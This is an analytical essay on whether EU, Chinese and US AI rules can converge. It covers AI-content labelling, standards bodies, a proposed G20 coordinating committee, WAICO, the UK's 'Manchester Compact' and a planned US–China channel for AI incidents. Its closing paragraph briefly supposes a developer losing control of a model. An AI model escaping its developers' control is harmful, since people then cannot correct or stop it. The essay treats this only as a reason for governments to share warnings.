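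Suppose a studio in Hamburg makes a video with a European AI tool and posts it on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin has to look for a field called "AIGC" in the file's data. If the European tool stores its mark elsewhere, Douyin may miss it and have to rely on the studio's declaration or its own detection software. A Chinese video posted in Europe may also have a problem, because the Chinese standard requires a mark in the file's data but leaves watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound, optional. A screenshot doesn't keep the file's data, so this kind of mark may not be robust enough for the EU.

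Under mutual recognition, each side would accept a hidden mark made under the other's rules. This would require at least four agreements:

1. A shared meaning. The Chinese field distinguishes content that is AI-generated, may be or is suspected to be. European software would need to know how to treat each of these.
2. A common test of durability. Both sides would have to agree on what a mark must survive, such as compression or cropping, and accept each other's test results.
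3. Protection against forgery. Each side would need a way to check that a mark really came from the company it names.
4. A limit on personal data. The Chinese mark includes a number for each item, which could lead back to the user if the company keeps records. European regulators would probably want that number left out or protected.

Visible labels could stay different, since each country can decide what its own viewers need to see.

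Companies can attach both marks to the same file without waiting for such a deal, and the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling is open to companies from any country. Recognition would mainly help platforms and viewers, who could then identify AI-generated content from abroad more reliably. The gain would be useful but modest, and even to achieve it, negotiators would have to settle questions of security and privacy.

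### Technical standards

An international standards body is the natural place to write a common test. John Seaman recommends this in *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, a 2024 brief from the French think tank Ifri. He wants governments to use the established committees of ISO and IEC, the two main international organisations for industrial standards. He also wants China and the EU to clarify how far foreign companies may take part in their domestic standard-setting, and asks for stronger safeguards against "malign influence" on standards.

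Both sides already send experts to these bodies. In Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), Jens Eskelund, a European business representative in China, welcomes this but warns that "activity is not the same as alignment". He fears that two sets of standards would raise costs for companies.

China has written nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The EU is slower, and its lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI. Because European standards are unfinished, Europe could still base them on international ones, but China also has few European standards to recognise.

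### Similar rules, different purposes

Critics object that two governments can use the same method to protect different things. The EU's tiers are based on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Jelinek writes that China's rules balance innovation with "social stability and security", and for the Communist Party stability includes control of information. *China walks perilous AI tightrope*, published by the American think tank CEPA, argues that Beijing regulates AI partly because AI threatens that control. Chinese censors would see a chatbot's accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre as a serious risk, while in Europe the same answer is ordinary free speech.

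This is a strong objection to the word "convergence", because a shared habit of ranking harms does not bring the two sides' rules much closer if they rank those harms differently. In *Anti-scale regulations*, Gómez-Hernández and García García (2026) write that the EU and China are a long way from a rapprochement on AI. They argue that the rivalry has already spread from bilateral disagreements to a contest over forums and coalitions.

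Supporters of cooperation reply that some subjects can be separated from values. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation*, an interview from July 2026, Abram, Sandvall and colleagues name technical safety and content labelling as areas where Europe and China might converge, and place state authority and individual rights among the deeper differences. The reply is convincing for much of technical safety, because a method for testing whether a model resists hackers works the same way in China and Europe, and neither side has to approve of the other's politics to use it.

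It is only partly convincing for labels. A label telling viewers that a video is artificial serves people under any government, but if it also helps identify who made the video, it is useful to a state that punishes satire. China lets users ask for content without a visible label, but the AI service must then keep a record for at least six months. European negotiators could accept labels that disclose artificial content and refuse to pass on information that helps identify its maker. They would have to separate the two within a single field of a file's data, so even a technical agreement on labels would involve a decision about rights.

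## Which institutions does he want, and what has come of the idea?

Even a modest deal on labels would need a place where officials from all three powers could negotiate and update it. Jelinek had suggested one in 2020 with Danil Kerimi, then at the World Economic Forum, and Wendell Wallach, then an ethicist at Yale University. Their paper, *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked the G20 to make this committee, the CCGAI, permanent.

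### The 2020 proposal

Jelinek and his co-authors doubted that countries could govern AI separately. AI is a collection of technologies whose risks vary by use, and it changes faster than regulators can act. Competition for leadership encourages innovation but weakens responsibility, and governments with different political systems write conflicting rules. They also feared that demands for digital sovereignty could turn into "technological nationalism", the theme of Jelinek's later book.

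They chose the G20 for its influence over international policy. It had also adopted AI principles in 2019, based on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They did not mention that China, the European Union and the United States are all members, alongside developing countries such as India and Brazil, though this may be the G20's greatest advantage for Jelinek's purposes.

The committee would have four main features:

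1. Coordination. It would link the G20's own working groups with outside organisations and divide the work among them, without competing with them.
2. Accountable procedures. It would take decisions under transparent rules that bind its members. It would also need a procedure for living with disagreement, because consensus would often be out of reach.
3. Foresight. It would monitor AI, give early warning of risks and study how existing rules fit together, where they conflict and what they miss.
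4. Public consultation. Civil society groups and countries outside the G20 would have a formal part in policy discussions, through a separate secretariat.

Heads of government would sit on the committee with representatives from outside government, and its co-chairs would rotate every year. It could only seek consensus and make recommendations, because Jelinek and his co-authors considered the centralisation that enforcement would require "neither feasible nor desirable". It could not, for example, make China or Europe change rules that it found incompatible. The committee's study of existing rules would probably have been its most useful product, since negotiators who want different countries' rules to work together first need to know where they clash.

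The authors wanted its agenda to range from direct threats, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and accidents, to slower changes, such as mass unemployment in poorer countries. They included security even though the G20 usually leaves it to others. They also warned that AI could help authoritarian states "slide into totalitarian regimes" and erode the institutions of democracies. Jelinek's 2024 essay on convergence does not repeat this warning.

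All G20 members would have to agree to the committee and pay for it, so Jelinek and his co-authors proposed a lighter Coordinating Forum (CFGAI) as a first step. Governments and other interested parties would meet regularly but voluntarily to discuss the committee's design and issue joint declarations. The G20 could hold these meetings without reforming itself.

### Would middle powers carry it?

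The authors acknowledged several obstacles. The great powers might refuse for fear of losing influence, nationalism was rising, and the G20 had a history of resisting reform. Large companies might also object, to keep their privileged, informal access to G20 governments.

They answered that middle powers, countries with some international weight but too little to set the terms alone, have a strong interest in such a body. The interest is real, but Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the G20 presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025, and none set up the committee. One explanation comes from Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, which describes coordination on AI as "close to impossible" at present because the United States and China put national advantage first while middle powers fall further behind in AI capacity. Countries that depend on American or Chinese technology have little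 to bargain with. Chatham House therefore advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis and for the opening it might create.

### What the G20 did instead

By December 2026 the G20 had set up neither the committee nor the forum, although it had discussed AI for a decade. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no talk of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. Successive presidencies added their own subjects, such as education under Argentina, workers' rights under Italy and bias in hiring software under Brazil. Turobov argues that the G20 deliberately kept AI out of its members' disputes and that this record gives regulators common reference points they can use later.

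The wording is weak evidence of cooperation, because the G20 works by consensus and neither Washington nor Beijing would approve a text that described it as an opponent. Turobov concedes that practical collaboration may be limited and that the documents hardly address who owns AI systems and who profits from them. The 2020 brief had put market power on the committee's agenda.

South Africa came closest to the proposal with an AI task force during its 2025 G20 presidency. The chair's statement, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), lists the OECD, the ITU and several other international organisations as partners, which resembles the coordination Jelinek wanted. The task force also discussed how common technical standards could help national data rules work together. It welcomed a voluntary programme to improve access to computing power and training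 in Africa, and a UNESCO service that advises governments on technology policy. But it created no permanent body and affirmed that each jurisdiction may regulate AI for itself. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg.

Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and has larger ambitions. In September 2026 it offered itself as an honest broker for a global AI deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

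- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a story in *Politico*, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Jelinek and his co-authors named several of the same problems six years earlier.

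The Compact would go further than their proposal in one respect, since the CCGAI would have had no role in checking developers. But Burnham wants an agreement, whereas they wanted an organisation. His announcement mentions no secretariat or permanent committee, so the next presidency could drop the subject.

The United Nations has come closer than the G20 to providing two of the four features. In July 2026, its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report, which is a form of foresight, and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which is open to far more countries than the G20. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that such new bodies could prove hollow.

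### Bletchley, the G7 and China's initiative

Jelinek judges later initiatives largely by who takes part. In a late-2023 interview with *TI Observer*, he called the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England "a significant success". Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding pledge to manage the risks of AI together. China and the United States had never before jointly endorsed such a text. At the summit, governments and leading companies also committed to testing advanced models before release (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

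He was sceptical of Britain's plan to become an international centre for such tests, objecting that it had no mandate and that American and Chinese companies were very unlikely to submit their models. He was mostly wrong about the American companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since let the British institute test models before release. The institute's first report on trends in advanced AI, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Chinese companies may be less willing, but the institute can download their open models and test them without asking.

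Jelinek also saw the new national testing institutes as a sign of fragmentation. Several countries have since formed a network and tested models together, so the institutes now also help countries cooperate, though China was not among the network's founders. He thought a global regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency might come only as developers approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people in most intellectual work.

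In his April 2024 essay, Jelinek criticised two other projects as exclusive. One was the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. The other was the first international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. He wrote that the treaty "predominantly promotes Western values".

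The charge fits the G7, which has a fixed membership and no developing country. It fits the treaty less well, because eleven countries from outside the Council, including Argentina, Mexico and Peru, helped to negotiate it, and others can join by invitation. A government that rejects the treaty's commitments on human rights and democracy would still feel unwelcome, but because of the treaty's content rather than its rules on who can join.

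He was much more favourable to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China announced in October 2023 at its third Belt and Road Forum. He presented it as a response to the neglect of the Global South and a step towards "a more inclusive global discourse". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up its principles as treating AI as a force for good, ensuring safety and promoting fairness, which few governments would object to.

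Jelinek faults the Western texts because a limited group of countries wrote them, but he praises the Chinese text for its intended audience. A single government wrote the Chinese text, so by the standard he applies to the Western texts, it is the least inclusive of the three.

### Does WAICO meet his criteria?

The initiative gained an institution in July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan,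 Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member joined.

Jelinek praised the initiative two years before WAICO, so his praise is not an endorsement of WAICO. His 2020 criteria can be applied to WAICO, with mixed results.

WAICO does best on inclusion. Countries such as Laos and Cameroon are full members, whereas the 2020 plan would have consulted them as outsiders. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, a practical benefit that G20 declarations seldom provide.

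WAICO does much worse on coordination, because two of the three powers whose rules Jelinek wants to connect are absent. The 2020 committee was also supposed to bring existing institutions together without competing with them. WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is a separate organisation outside the UN system. Chan and Alden warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split technical standards and disrupt AI supply chains. WAICO could make that more likely if its members adopt their own standards.

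Accountability is the hardest criterion to judge. The 2020 brief called for transparent rules and rotating co-chairs so that no country would dominate. Xinhua's reports on the agreement describe WAICO's aims but not its voting rules, budget or method of choosing leaders. Its seat in Shanghai does not show whether China will dominate it, since the UN has its headquarters in New York and often defies Washington. If the members can outvote China, WAICO could resemble the body Jelinek had in mind for the Global South, though it would still need a link to Europe and the United States.

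China Observers' *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe’s Strategic Dilemma*, by the Indonesian analyst Ronny Sasmita, cautions against treating the members as a Chinese bloc. Many of them probably want technology and investment, and Indonesia has kept its ties with American technology companies. Sasmita calls this diversification. But he also says China could gain influence without anyone's loyalty, because switching becomes expensive once a country has built its systems on Chinese technology and standards.

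### Official talks among the three powers

China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, have begun to deal with each other directly. They held one official round of talks on AI under Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. CISS has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019.

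China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in September, as part of wider trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

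The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the channel to let each side send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its own models. On 17 November the talks were still pending, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

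Europe takes no part in these talks, and the EU and China appear to have held only two High-Level Digital Dialogues of their own, the last in 2023. According to Gómez-Hernández and García García, the first, in 2020, was encouraging, and China promised fair market competition and better protection of intellectual property. At the second, the EU stressed human rights, and the two sides' differences over AI became plain. The EU and China both signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. They can still agree on a short text about inclusive and sustainable AI, but this has not led to regular negotiations. Of the three powers Jelinek hoped to connect, the United States and China have made the most progress with each other, although he regarded them as the fiercest rivals.

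Researchers have worked out in more detail than officials what governments could do together. In November 2026 Zeng Yi, of Renmin University in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. The contributors include Kerimi, Jelinek's co-author from 2020, and experts from Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution.

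Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most countries had laws and institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying that companies keep their commitments. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border warnings and joint exercises were among the largest gaps. The report recommends comparable safety tests, ways to check commitments, and joint responses to incidents. These recommendations are more specific than anything in the 2020 proposal. The US-China channel would begin to fill one of the gaps.

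The report is a limited model of cooperation because its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference, no major American AI developer contributed, and it leaves out military uses.

### Inclusion or influence?

Critics think Western supporters of inclusion unintentionally help Beijing. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian security think tank, calls China's diplomacy "largely self-serving". It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage. Xi objects when others stretch national security to restrict AI, yet his own government uses rare earths as leverage.

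In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) find, as CEPA does, that the party's political concerns shape the rules China might export. A safety benchmark from a government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical issues. If other countries copied such standards, Chinese companies could sell to them more easily, while American companies would face higher costs and awkward political choices.

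This evidence weakens Jelinek's account of the Chinese initiative, which leaves out what Beijing stands to gain. But it doesn't show that the strategy will succeed. The Strategist itself notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008, revised it in 2014 and won few supporters. The evidence also doesn't show that others should stay away. Like Jelinek, Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in multilateral bodies, but for nearly the opposite reason. They want it to shape those bodies because China gains most when the United States is absent.

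The argument against excluding China is that it leaves shared risks unmanaged. Before the Bletchley summit, the former British prime minister Liz Truss objected that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". A writer in the South China Morning Post conceded that she might be right but defended inviting China because it is second only to the United States in AI investment and development. A safety agreement without China would not cover many of the models that need to be safe. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) also considered AI safety one of the few areas in which Britain and China could both gain.

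Truss's objection is strong against promises that nobody can check, such as a pledge not to build a certain kind of system, but weaker against an exchange of warnings. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model and Beijing told Washington, the United States would benefit even if China broke every other promise. Either government might still keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and the planned channel offers no obvious way for the other to find out.
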